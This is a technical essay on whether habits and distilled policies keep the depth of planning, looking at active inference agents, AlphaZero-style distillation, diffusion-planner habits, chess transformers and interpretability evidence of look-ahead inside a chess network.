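Behaviour alone can't show whether the rat was still evaluating its plans after trial 48. Friston and colleagues accept that any behaviour can look optimal under some set of preferences, a result called the complete class theorem. But the equations of their model show that the rat was still evaluating them. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing each option's weight by the total for all eleven, so the rat can't compute the habit's probability without a G for every plan. The rat also uses these G values to update its precision. Its next move depends on all the options too, because it acts to fulfil a prediction averaged over them, with likelier options counting for more.

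The rat that walks to the devalued food has therefore just computed that another plan would suit it better. This makes it counterfactually deep on the occurrent reading, a standard most people would expect a habit not to meet. The comparison affects the probabilities, and a large enough difference in G would reverse the choice, as the roadworks did for the robot. This is a reply to the objection that the rat doesn't base its choice on the comparison because it would have made the same choice without it.

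In *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference*, Maisto, Friston and Pezzulo (2019) instead liken the 2016 model's habit selection to skipping planning and evaluation. They also suggest that a very probable habit can exclude its rivals through "Ockham's window", a rule that keeps only options with a high enough prior probability. A program could save computation by applying such a rule before scoring the plans, but the rule is an addition to the model's equations, which score every option. As written, the 2016 model shows that an agent can fail a devaluation test while still simulating alternatives.

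Planning continues in a simpler model too. The model in *An Active Inference Perspective on Habit Learning* (Schwöbel, Marković and Kiebel, 2019) has no separate habit option. The agent's habit is its prior over plans, which it multiplies by a goal-directed evaluation on every trial. In simulations, the agent chose between two slot machines, and the better machine changed after 100 trials. When the change was sudden, the agent with habits detected it and did better overall than one without, because its habits made its choices less noisy. When the odds drifted slowly, no single result was surprising enough to reveal the change. The agent with habits stuck with the worse machine, while the other agent switched soon after trial 100.

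Chen and colleagues go further by removing plans. Their simulated mouse trained for 32 days in a branching maze, with eight trials a day, and between days it pruned plans that it didn't need to explain its own behaviour. Mice in changeable mazes kept a broad repertoire of plans, while mice in stable mazes specialised. A specialist still compares its remaining plans but no longer evaluates those it has pruned, and an agent with only one plan left would have nothing to compare. This suggests that occurrent depth comes in degrees, since two agents can both simulate alternatives while one covers far fewer of them.

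### Belief-based and belief-free choice

Friston and colleagues conclude that the usual distinction between model-based and model-free behaviour matters less than the one between belief-based and belief-free behaviour. A belief-free choice depends only on the agent's current state, whereas a belief-based choice depends on what the agent believes about that state, including how unsure it is. In their example, an owl that knows where a mouse is can fly straight to it, but an owl that doesn't know should first fly somewhere with a better view. The mouse may be in the same spot in both cases, so the right action can't depend on the state of the world alone.

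The same argument explains why a model isn't enough. Dynamic programming uses a model of the maze to give each state a value. If the rat always knows its state, the cue has no value as a source of information. Dynamic programming is therefore model-based but belief-free. It counts as planning under the usual division, but the new one groups it with model-free learning, which also looks up state values.

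Friston and colleagues mention a way round this, which is to treat each possible belief as a state and give it a value. They object that beliefs vary continuously, so the computation soon becomes unmanageable. But a trained network might approximate the result. Given the probability that the food is on the left, it could learn to check the cue at 50 percent and go straight to the left arm at 99 percent. Its choice would be based on beliefs but would take only one pass, with no rollouts.

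So the new division helps explain why agents look for information, but it doesn't separate agents that simulate from those that don't. The rat's cue-seeking habit also shows this, since it works without any measure of uncertainty. Visiting the cue is a sensible first move wherever the food is. The habit goes wrong when the rat already knows where the food is. When the food stayed on one side, the rat kept checking the cue.

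Friston and colleagues also argue that, if one accepts their account, no model-free scheme can be learned independently of goal-directed behaviour. This holds for their rat, whose habit begins as a copy of its planned behaviour, but not for every agent that combines active inference with habits, since some learn the habit directly from reward.

### Three ways to cache a plan

Maisto and colleagues tried to avoid the computation that the 2016 equations still require. Their agent stores (caches) the probabilities it gave each plan in each state so it can reuse them. They tested three versions of the agent in a larger maze with ten locations and four possible food sites. The agent had 17 plans and ran 40 trials, and the food moved to a different site at trial 21.

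Normally the agent infers its state, predicts where it could go next, evaluates whole plans, chooses one and acts. The versions differ in how far they get before they consult the cache:

- In the first, the agent consults the cache before anything else. If one plan had a probability above 0.9 in the situation it was in last time, it carries out that plan without further thought.
- The second version first infers the present situation and predicts the next states. If it expects to reach a state where a cached plan exceeds 0.9, it takes that plan.
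- The third starts evaluating plans in full, but stops as soon as a simulated path reaches a state where a cached plan exceeds 0.9.

The average trial took 5.4, 6.0 and 8.3 milliseconds respectively. From about the fifth trial, the second version began to use the cache for the last of its four moves, and the habit then spread back to earlier moves. In the third version, habits appeared equally often at every move, because looking ahead let the agent reach confident cached results from the start.

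After the food moved, all three versions went to the old site for a few trials. These failures made the agent less sure of its situation, so no cached plan exceeded the threshold and full planning resumed. Maisto and colleagues suggest that habits may persist much longer in overtrained animals because the animals fail to notice that the situation has changed, rather than because of caching itself.

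The first version is the most rigid. Maisto and colleagues compare it to someone who hears that the office coffee machine is broken and goes to it anyway. A delivery robot of this kind would ignore the notice about the bridge and drive to the barrier. Unlike the policy robot, it would start planning again after enough failures.

Caching is safe only if the agent knows how each plan changes its state, its preferences stay fixed, it visits each state exactly once, and one of its plans is suitable as a habit. Devaluation changes the agent's preferences, but the cached probabilities still reflect the old ones. Caching also makes the agent explore less well, since a stored score doesn't change when information becomes more valuable.

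While the first version relies on its cache, it simulates nothing, so it fails the occurrent reading. It meets the capacity reading because its planner is intact and can take over without retraining. The third version is harder to classify because it simulates but may stop after a single path, with nothing to compare it to.

### Habitual networks

A cache needs an entry for every state, which is impossible when the agent sees the world through a camera. Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, use a neural network instead. Their agent plans by searching a tree of simulated futures, exploring mainly the promising branches. After each choice, it trains a "habitual network" to output the chosen action when given the state it was in.

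Each training example contains only the action the search chose. If the search would send the agent left 60 percent of the time and right 40 percent, the network can learn those proportions over many similar occasions. But the examples don't include the outcomes the search predicted for either action, so any information about those outcomes has to come from elsewhere or develop inside the network.

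The network can choose an action alone in one pass, or it can guide the search, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. In a state the search hasn't explored, the search relies on the network to pick what to try. In explored states, the more often the search has tried an action, the less the network's output counts towards trying it again.

The agent stops planning once the leading action's share of visits in the search exceeds an even split by a set threshold, or once it reaches a limit on the number of simulations. With four actions, an even split is 25 percent, so with a threshold of 0.1, the search ends when one action has more than 35 percent of the visits.

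The best threshold varied by task. When the agent sorted shapes using four actions, it performed best at about 0.8. By the rule as stated, no action's share can exceed an even split by more than 0.75, so the search must have run to its limit every time. In a three-dimensional environment with obstacles and rewards, the best threshold was about 0.1, which let the search stop much earlier. Full tree search was also slow, taking Fountas and colleagues about four days to produce performance curves, compared with 10 hours per agent for the habitual network and for one-step planning.

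An agent satisfies the occurrent reading when its network guides a search, because it is then simulating alternatives, but not when the network acts alone. Like the planning robot that drives by a copied network on ordinary days, an agent whose network acts alone satisfies the capacity reading only while it keeps its planner.

### Habits learned from reward

*Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) reverses the usual order, in which an agent plans first and then forms habits by copying its plans. As a simulated robot explores a maze, one network learns a habit by reinforcement learning and also learns to predict what the robot's cameras will see. The robot can plan once the network has learned both.

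A set of internal variables influences both the robot's movements and its predictions. When the robot acts from habit, it samples these variables from a distribution based on its recent experience. To plan, it takes an image of its goal location and repeatedly adjusts the variables until the views it predicts for the next few steps match that image. It then uses the adjusted variables to move.

In the test, the reward was in one of two corners, and the robot couldn't see which. Its habit was to try one corner and then the other. When Han and colleagues gave it an image from the correct corner, it went there directly. It also kept the skills it had gained through habit, such as avoiding obstacles.

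A later version of this design runs both processes and gives more weight to whichever is more certain. It stops planning early once the combined result is precise enough, but always completes at least one round. A dominant habit can therefore coexist with some planning, as in the 2016 model.

The robot's habit fails the historical reading because it came from rewards for real movements rather than from a planner's simulations. It may do better on the encoded reading than a network trained only to copy actions. The habit uses the same internal states as the predictions, so those states may contain information about what the robot would see. Tests would have to show whether that information covers actions the robot doesn't take.

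These designs switch between habit and planning or combine their outputs. A system can also start with a learned policy as its first guess and refine it by simulation, an approach called control as hybrid inference. Such a system meets the occurrent reading as long as the refinement compares simulated alternatives. If it skips the refinement in familiar situations, it is in the same position as an agent that acts from its habitual network but keeps its planner.

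### Planning from stored successes

In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) retain planning but greatly reduce the model it uses. They began with 21,280 frames of random play in a simple version of Pong and picked out sequences that ran from one hit to the next without a miss, 1,024 frames in all. Building a model from these frames took about 18 seconds on a personal computer.

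The resulting model contains only ways to succeed. It groups the frames into just under 256 short events, each of which can lead to at most three others. The agent chooses what to do by working backwards from a hit, the method Friston, Salvatori and colleagues use to define intentional behaviour. Almost every event in the model has a path to a hit within 16 steps.

This agent is nearly the opposite of the policy robot. It evaluates alternatives when it chooses, so it meets the occurrent reading if working backwards through a model counts as simulation. But nothing simulated alternatives while the model was being built. The failures it excludes were real misses in random play, much as natural selection eliminates real viruses. Its model also covers very few alternatives, because it includes several ways of reaching the ball but not what follows a miss.

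### Newer designs

In work from 2025 and 2026, agents mostly still evaluate plans at the moment of choice. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) calculates expected free energy for every plan it considers and updates the plans' probabilities at each step. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) adds a prior based on working backwards from preferred states, as in the Pong model. *AXIOM* keeps a running estimate of which actions scored well, which is a kind of short-term habit, but this estimate guides the next round of simulations rather than replacing them.

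*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes an agent that works out, before it moves, how it would respond to each thing it might observe. This is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, but the agent computes it afresh, as it would a plan. In a maze with a helpful cue, this agent and a sophisticated inference agent performed almost perfectly. An agent that scored only fixed sequences of actions visited the cue in 66 percent of episodes and otherwise took a safe option, because it couldn't plan to react to the cue.

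*The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* describes the design closest to the policy robot, in which a network is trained on expected free energy so that it can act in a single pass. The network's output can also serve as the habit term for a planner. The proposal is mathematical and includes no experiments, so it is unknown how well such a network would cope with devaluation or a closed bridge.

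### The designs on the five readings

The table classifies each agent as it is when its habit or stored result is influencing the choice. The "encoded" column describes the contents of that stored result, not the agent's wider model.

| Design | Occurrent | Capacity | Encoded | Historical | Behavioural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit as an eleventh option (Friston and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Traces of other possible moves | Yes, at least at first | Fails after late devaluation |
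| Habit as a prior over plans (Schwöbel and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No, only past use | Yes | Fails when the odds drift slowly |
| First caching version (Maisto and colleagues) | No | Yes | Rankings of plans | Yes | Fails just after a change |
| Second and third caching versions | Borderline | Yes | Rankings of plans | Yes | Better when a cue reveals the change |
| Habitual network guiding a search (Fountas and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Depends on the network | Yes | Depends on the model and search |
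| Habitual network acting alone | No | Only with its planner | Depends on the network | Yes | Where it matches the planner |
| Habit learned from reward (Han and colleagues) | No | Yes | Depends on the network | No | Fails to use a known goal |
| Backward planning in Pong | Yes, if working backwards counts | Yes | Only routes to success | No | On situations its model covers |

The cache is the clearest case of information that is not enough to satisfy the encoded reading. If it gives one plan a probability of 0.90 and another 0.05, we can infer that their expected free energies differ by about 2.9 at a precision of 1, which is how much better the agent judged the first plan to be. Like a learned action value, this difference leaves out what the second plan would have led to, which could be an empty arm, a longer walk or a place the agent knew too little about.

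## How search is distilled into a policy network

Distillation means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower procedure. In the programs that mastered Go and chess in the late 2010s, that procedure was a tree search, and the networks were trained on records of it that were much like cached plan probabilities. Researchers have measured how well such networks play with and without the search, so board games offer unusually good evidence about what a planner keeps after it is compiled into a policy.

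### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes a training loop with an "expert" and an "apprentice". The expert is a tree search, which works slowly on one position at a time. The apprentice is a neural network that gives every move a probability in a single pass. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from each one, and the apprentice trains on the results. The next expert uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to explore first, so it finds better moves with the same amount of search, and the loop repeats. The two parts complement each other because, as *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out, a network can apply what it learns to other positions, which a search can't do.

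Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Their search ran 10,000 simulations per move. They trained one network to copy only the move the search chose, and another to copy the share of simulations the search gave each move. The networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent, but the one trained on shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning roughly three games in four. When two moves are almost equally good, their shares are similar, so training penalizes this network only slightly for confusing them, and it can become more accurate on positions where a mistake matters.

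After training on another 300,000 positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. One pass through the network now played about as well as 10,000 simulations, although this was a basic search that finished its simulated games with random moves. The network was even more useful for guiding the search. The guided search beat the unguided version in 97 percent of games, whereas an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent.

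### One update in AlphaZero

DeepMind independently developed the same method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, then extended it to chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, which starts from random play and the rules of the game. Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. In training, each search runs 800 simulations. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring moves with few visits so far, a high probability from the network and good average results. It stops at a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages along the path.

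Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2. The search then visits A 600 times, B 150 times and C 50 times. Dividing by 800 gives training targets of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The program adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the predicted result v with the actual result z. The second compares the network's probabilities p with the search's targets π, and the third discourages large weights θ. In the example, the second term starts at 0.96 and would fall to 0.70 if the network matched the targets exactly.

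The network computes each probability from a score, and training raises or lowers that score in proportion to the difference between the target and the probability. The differences are +0.35 for A, −0.21 for B and −0.14 for C. Adding them to the scores in full would change the probabilities to about 0.53, 0.30 and 0.16. In practice, the program combines the corrections from 4,096 positions at a time. The network uses the same weights for every position, so an update for one also changes its output for others.

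The target keeps the ranking of the moves and a rough measure of how much the search favoured each one. It leaves out the opponent's replies. Perhaps the search favoured B less because the opponent could answer with a knight fork that wins a rook, and most of the 150 simulations of B ran into it. The target for B is 0.19, but it could have been the same if B were merely slow. The number also reflects more than the quality of the move, because the search visits a move more often if the network already favoured it. Anthony and colleagues mention that a plan from their search fits into a vector of well under a kilobyte.

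The result z doesn't supply the missing information, because it comes from the game the program played, in which it probably chose A. But the fork will have happened in other games, and from those the network will have learned that such positions usually lose. The network may then contain information about what is wrong with B that the search's verdict on B didn't supply. So the training target alone doesn't show whether the network is deep on the encoded reading.

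### Playing without the search

The final version of AlphaGo Zero was much weaker without search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the network was rated 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. If the rating scale holds over so large a gap, the 2,130-point difference implies odds of more than 100,000 to one in favor of the version with search. Some of the difference probably reflects the longer search, since a training search of 1,600 simulations took only about 0.4 seconds. The network alone was still nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (rated 3,144), which used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

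Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison in chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, in three ways:

| Program | Most probable move | Best position one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

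In the middle column, the program tries each legal move on an internal board, uses the network to evaluate the new position, and plays the move with the best result. Because it simulates the immediate outcome of every alternative, it meets the occurrent reading, though only one move deep. Chess programmers nonetheless call this playing without search. Looking one move ahead recovers about a third of what AlphaZero loses without its search and about a fifth of what Leela loses.

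### Chess from a large transformer

Ruoss and colleagues also tried to distil Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position from 10 million online games, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion move evaluations and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. Their largest network had 270 million parameters.

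The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, while the Stockfish version that had labelled its training data reached 2,713. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap between the network's two ratings: people resign lost positions that programs would play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network solved 95.4 percent of the test puzzles, and only 1.33 percent of those puzzles started from a position in the training data, so memorization can't explain its strength.

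Like any system with learned action values, this player compares alternatives without simulating what follows them, so it is not quite a chess version of the policy robot. Its network takes a position and one legal move and estimates the chance of winning. The program runs the network for every legal move, typically about 30, and picks the move with the highest estimate. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network that goes straight from a position to a move, which is much closer to the policy robot. When they trained small versions of both networks on the same amount of data, the direct one was about 250 points weaker. They suspect it would have nearly caught up if it had learned from Stockfish's preferences over all the moves.

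The direct network also kept less information about the moves it didn't choose. In a comparison based on the same games, it picked Stockfish's best move 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 63.0 percent for the network trained on evaluations. The gap was wider for rankings of all the legal moves, where the correlation with Stockfish's ranking was 0.12 for the direct network and 0.26 for the other (1 is perfect agreement). The evaluation-trained network had about 30 times as many training examples, because each position supplied one for every legal move. But the result fits the visit-count example, in that copying only a planner's choices can produce good play while preserving little about the alternatives.

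Some of the large network's failures come from its input. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network receives only the current position, so it can't detect the repetition. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a check for moves that would cause an immediate draw. The check doesn't help the player avoid a repetition that the opponent can force several moves later.

The network also had trouble finishing games that it was winning easily. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, however long it would take. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three moves but chose a route that took five. The longer route would also work if the network kept to it, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to another winning plan each turn. In their online games, Ruoss and colleagues therefore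 let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network estimated a chance of winning above 99 percent for each and Stockfish also rated them as winning, so the player sometimes relied on search to finish a game.

A network can still make choices that look far-sighted. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a position in which the network moves to trap a white rook if White has a pawn on a particular square. Without the pawn, the trap doesn't work and the network no longer tries it. Its choice depends on a detail that matters only for later moves. This could come from look-ahead inside the network or from recognising a pattern, and the move alone doesn't show which.

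### The amortization gap

Amortized answers are usually somewhat worse than ones computed case by case, and the part of the shortfall that comes from sharing one network is the amortization gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) separates it from a second source of error:

$$\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q_{\text{net}}\|p]}_{\text{total gap}}=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q^{*}\|p]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q_{\text{net}}\|p]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q^{*}\|p]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

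Here p is the correct distribution, q* is the best one that the chosen form of output allows, and q_net is the network's output. Suppose that at one junction the correct distribution is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, but the policy robot can't give either turn a probability above 0.8. Its best possible output, 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, would leave a gap of 0.04. If the network doesn't distinguish this junction from a similar one and outputs 0.5 for each turn, the total gap is 0.51. The other 0.47 is the amortization gap, which a separate computation for this junction would remove.

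*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps in networks that infer hidden causes from images. Each gap made up nearly half of the total on handwritten digits, but on small colour photographs the amortization gap was much larger than the other. A bigger network reduced it, which is consistent with Ruoss and colleagues' finding that larger networks copied Stockfish better.

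Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to networks that control simulated bodies. They found that the gap only slightly affected the finished policy's performance, though it made exploration worse during training. They consider such a network's inability to adapt to a new objective a separate problem. The objective affects the network only through training, after it has produced an output, so changing the objective later doesn't change what the network does. Their alternative starts with a proposed action distribution, calculates how changing it would alter the score, and gives this information to a network that revises the proposal. This version improved its choices under a value estimate it hadn't trained with.

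More training data of the same kind doesn't necessarily solve this, because an amortized system only becomes a better model of its dataset, as *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains. A network trained to imitate players can still outplay them, because it can average out their individual mistakes. Expert iteration goes further by producing a better dataset in each round.

### Rare positions, changed rules and changed goals

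In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a compiled policy handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's best move directly from a position. They removed every position that requires a promoted pawn, such as one with three white queens, from the training data. They then recorded whether the network's moves were legal and whether they matched Stockfish's.

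| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 white knights, with extra rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's ability to follow how pieces move declined much less than its ability to choose good moves. How often it matched Stockfish's top move somewhat exaggerates the decline, because a starting position usually has many good moves and the network may pick one that Stockfish ranks second or third. Even so, its move was nearly always in Stockfish's top ten in ordinary positions, but rarely in positions with the extra knights. It scored 67.7 percent on puzzles with promoted pieces, where only one move is good, compared with 70.5 percent on ordinary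 puzzles, so unfamiliar pieces alone don't make it play badly.

In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a random order, so memorized openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network was rated 2,054 in ordinary chess and 1,539 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues found that their network adapted its strategy to some extent but remained weaker than programs that search, though the gap was smaller in games against Lichess users.

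Changed goals are harder still. In the variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. A policy that learned to pursue checkmate therefore has no king to attack when it plays Black. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde either, because its program also treats checkmate as the goal, so Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, which has built-in support for chess variants. As with the planning robot and the ferry, search helps only if the program can represent the change. If it can, the next search will use the new goal, whereas the network would need new training.

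### Planners also rely on compiled judgement

Almost every chess search has to cut some lines off before the game ends and estimate how good the resulting positions are. AlphaGo Zero's search uses its network to make such estimates and never plays a simulated game to the end. Stockfish 16 also evaluates positions with a neural network, which learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human rules of thumb. Like AlphaGo, both programs combine search with a neural network.

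Better judgement can replace a lot of searching. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and the version of Stockfish it played examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search also makes up for errors in its network, because it averages many evaluations and the errors tend to cancel out. A conventional chess search picks the best line against the best replies, so a single large evaluation error can determine which move it chooses.

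The same dependence would affect the planning robot. If it simulates only five junctions ahead, it needs an estimate of how long the rest of the trip will take. Suppose that estimate comes from old trips and the closed bridge is eight junctions away. The robot could simulate the first five junctions correctly and still set off towards the bridge. Both robots would be relying on compiled knowledge that ignores the closure, but the planning robot would find the problem by simulation once the bridge came within five junctions, while the policy robot would drive up to the barrier.

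The visit-count example therefore slightly exaggerates what distillation discards. The search may have found that B allows a fork, but it probably didn't simulate the game to its end after the rook was lost. It stopped there and used the network's low estimate of the position. On the occurrent reading, AlphaZero is counterfactually deep only as far as its simulated moves extend.

Real planners have good reason to rely on learned judgement. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes that search has struggled with large numbers of possible actions, with chance and hidden information, and with continuous movements. A planner can't list every continuous movement, because there are infinitely many ways to turn a wheel, for example.

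### Turning a diffusion planner into a habit

Robots often face all of these difficulties. A diffusion planner handles continuous movement by starting with random noise and refining it in repeated passes into a plausible sequence of future states. This can take more than a tenth of a second per decision, even on a good graphics processor. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to convert such planners into fast habits, using a later version of Han and colleagues' design for combining habits with planning.

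The method trains two encoders. One receives the current state and the action the planner chose, and a decoder learns to reconstruct that action from the encoder's output. The other receives only the state, and training pulls its output towards the first encoder's output. After training, the second encoder and the decoder can produce an action without the planner. Because the decoder reconstructs only the planner's action, the habit doesn't have to learn the future states that led the planner to choose that action.

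The finished system generates five candidate actions, and a learned critic picks the one with the best estimated value, so the system isn't purely reflexive. Lu and colleagues compared it with Diffusion Veteran, which had the highest average scores of the four diffusion planners they tested, and with a network trained by ordinary distillation. Higher scores are better, and the speeds are for a laptop processor.

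| Tasks | Planner's score | Habit's score | Ordinary distillation | Planner's decisions per second | Habit's decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running | 83.5 | 89.2 | 85.0 | 7.5 | 1,330 |
| Kitchen tasks | 83.8 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 2.7 | 386 |
| Mazes with a four-legged robot | 83.2 | 80.3 | 61.0 | 0.7 | 908 |
| Simple two-dimensional mazes | 163.6 | 164.5 | 159.9 | 2.8 | 1,533 |

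The habit was about 140 to 1,300 times as fast as the planner, with similar average scores. But it did worse in one large maze for the four-legged robot, scoring 65.2 to the planner's 80.0. Without the critic, the habit scored only 3.8 there, while ordinary distillation scored 72.0. In that maze, at least, the habit's success depended on comparing candidate actions as well as copying the planner.

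The comparison uses stored value estimates and doesn't simulate what would follow each action, so the habit fails the occurrent reading even though it considers alternatives. The planner's status is less clear, since a diffusion planner that generates a single future has nothing to compare it with. On the behavioural reading, the benchmark scores support the habit only for the tasks it trained on and don't show what it would do if the goal changed.

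### Language models and written reasoning

Language models can also play board games from compiled knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, continue the record of each game. It reached a rating of 1,755 against programs and solved 66.5 percent of the puzzles. Nobody had trained it specifically to copy a chess engine, but as Mészáros and colleagues observe, text from the internet contains many decisions that people reached by reasoning, so training on it distils some of that reasoning into the network.

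There are two ways to add search to such a model. In external search, a separate program keeps the tree of possible moves and uses the model to suggest and evaluate them, much as AlphaZero's search uses its network. In internal search, the model itself writes out possible lines of play and then chooses among them. Models do the same kind of thing outside games when they reason in writing before answering. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes this as a very basic form of direct optimization.

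Developers can also distil that reasoning by having a model work through many problems in writing, deleting the working, and training the model to give the final answers immediately. Suppose a model reasons about the same chess position 80 times, choosing move A 64 times and move B 16 times. Training on all the answers gives targets of 0.8 and 0.2, which serve the same purpose as AlphaZero's visit counts. If one attempt rejected B because of a knight fork, that explanation is deleted with the rest of the working.

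Removing the written reasoning also removes steps of computation. When a model writes, each new word can build on the words before it, so a long piece of reasoning can have far more steps in sequence than a single pass. A model that answers directly has only its fixed number of layers, so it must find a shorter method or recognise the type of problem. Mészáros and colleagues cite a conjecture that transformers can learn a method that extends to longer problems than those in training when the method is a short program in a language built from operations that suit a transformer. If this is right, some kinds of reasoning should distil much better than others, even with equally good training data.

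Unlike the policy robot, a language model that has learned to answer directly may still be able to reason in writing when asked. It would then meet the capacity reading, much like a planning robot that drives by a copied network on ordinary days. If someone asks why it rejected B, it may find the knight fork again. But it would be working that out after the choice, so its explanation wouldn't show that the fork had influenced the direct answer.

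## Look-ahead found inside policy networks

Unlike asking a model why it rejected a move, examining its internal activity while it chooses can sometimes show what influenced the choice. A policy network might plan even without a separate program that searches through its options, because a single pass through a large network involves many stages of computation, and training might have shaped some of them for planning. Researchers have looked for such planning in networks that play chess, solve box-pushing puzzles and write rhyming verse.

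### What counts as internal look-ahead

Full internal look-ahead meets three conditions. First, the network's activity represents future states or moves beyond the action it is about to take. Second, the network represents these futures for more than one candidate action and compares the candidates. Third, altering these representations changes the network's choice.

Suppose the engineers record the activity in the policy robot's network as the robot approaches Mill Lane. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the activity, and it correctly predicts that a right turn leads to the market square. That would satisfy the encoded reading, provided the probe hadn't just learned the town's layout during its own training. But the network might contain this information without using it. To test this, the engineers could alter the activity so that the probe predicts a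 dead end instead, and see whether the robot becomes less likely to turn right.

A network may represent only one future, even if that future affects its choice. A pianist can anticipate the next bar without having considered a different one, and a network that represents only the moves it is going to make could be carrying out a habit with several steps. Under the occurrent reading, the network must simulate outcomes for at least two actions and prefer one action because of how those outcomes compare. It can simulate them one after another.

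Researchers differ on how much a network must do to count as planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It reserves "search" for generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best, which is close to what the occurrent reading requires.

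### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero that was trained on the results of tree searches. They ran it without search, so it chose each move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could look for information about a move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

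Many chess positions need no look-ahead, so "Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of Leela didn't. About 22,500 of 900,000 online puzzles qualified. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move, the third in the sequence, before it plays the knight move.

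Their main method was activation patching. They ran Leela on a puzzle and on a copy with a small change, such as an extra piece, chosen to affect Leela's preferred move much more than the weaker network's. They then reran the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If Leela's confidence in the right move fell, that square had held information the choice depended on. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect among the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle averaged only 0.55.

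Attention heads, which move information between squares, provided more evidence. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million such connections, and setting this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles. This suggests the network computes what the piece could do from its new square.

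A probe also identified the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights. The network therefore contains information about later moves that was missing from the visit counts it was trained on. This meets the requirement of the encoded reading, at least along the winning line.

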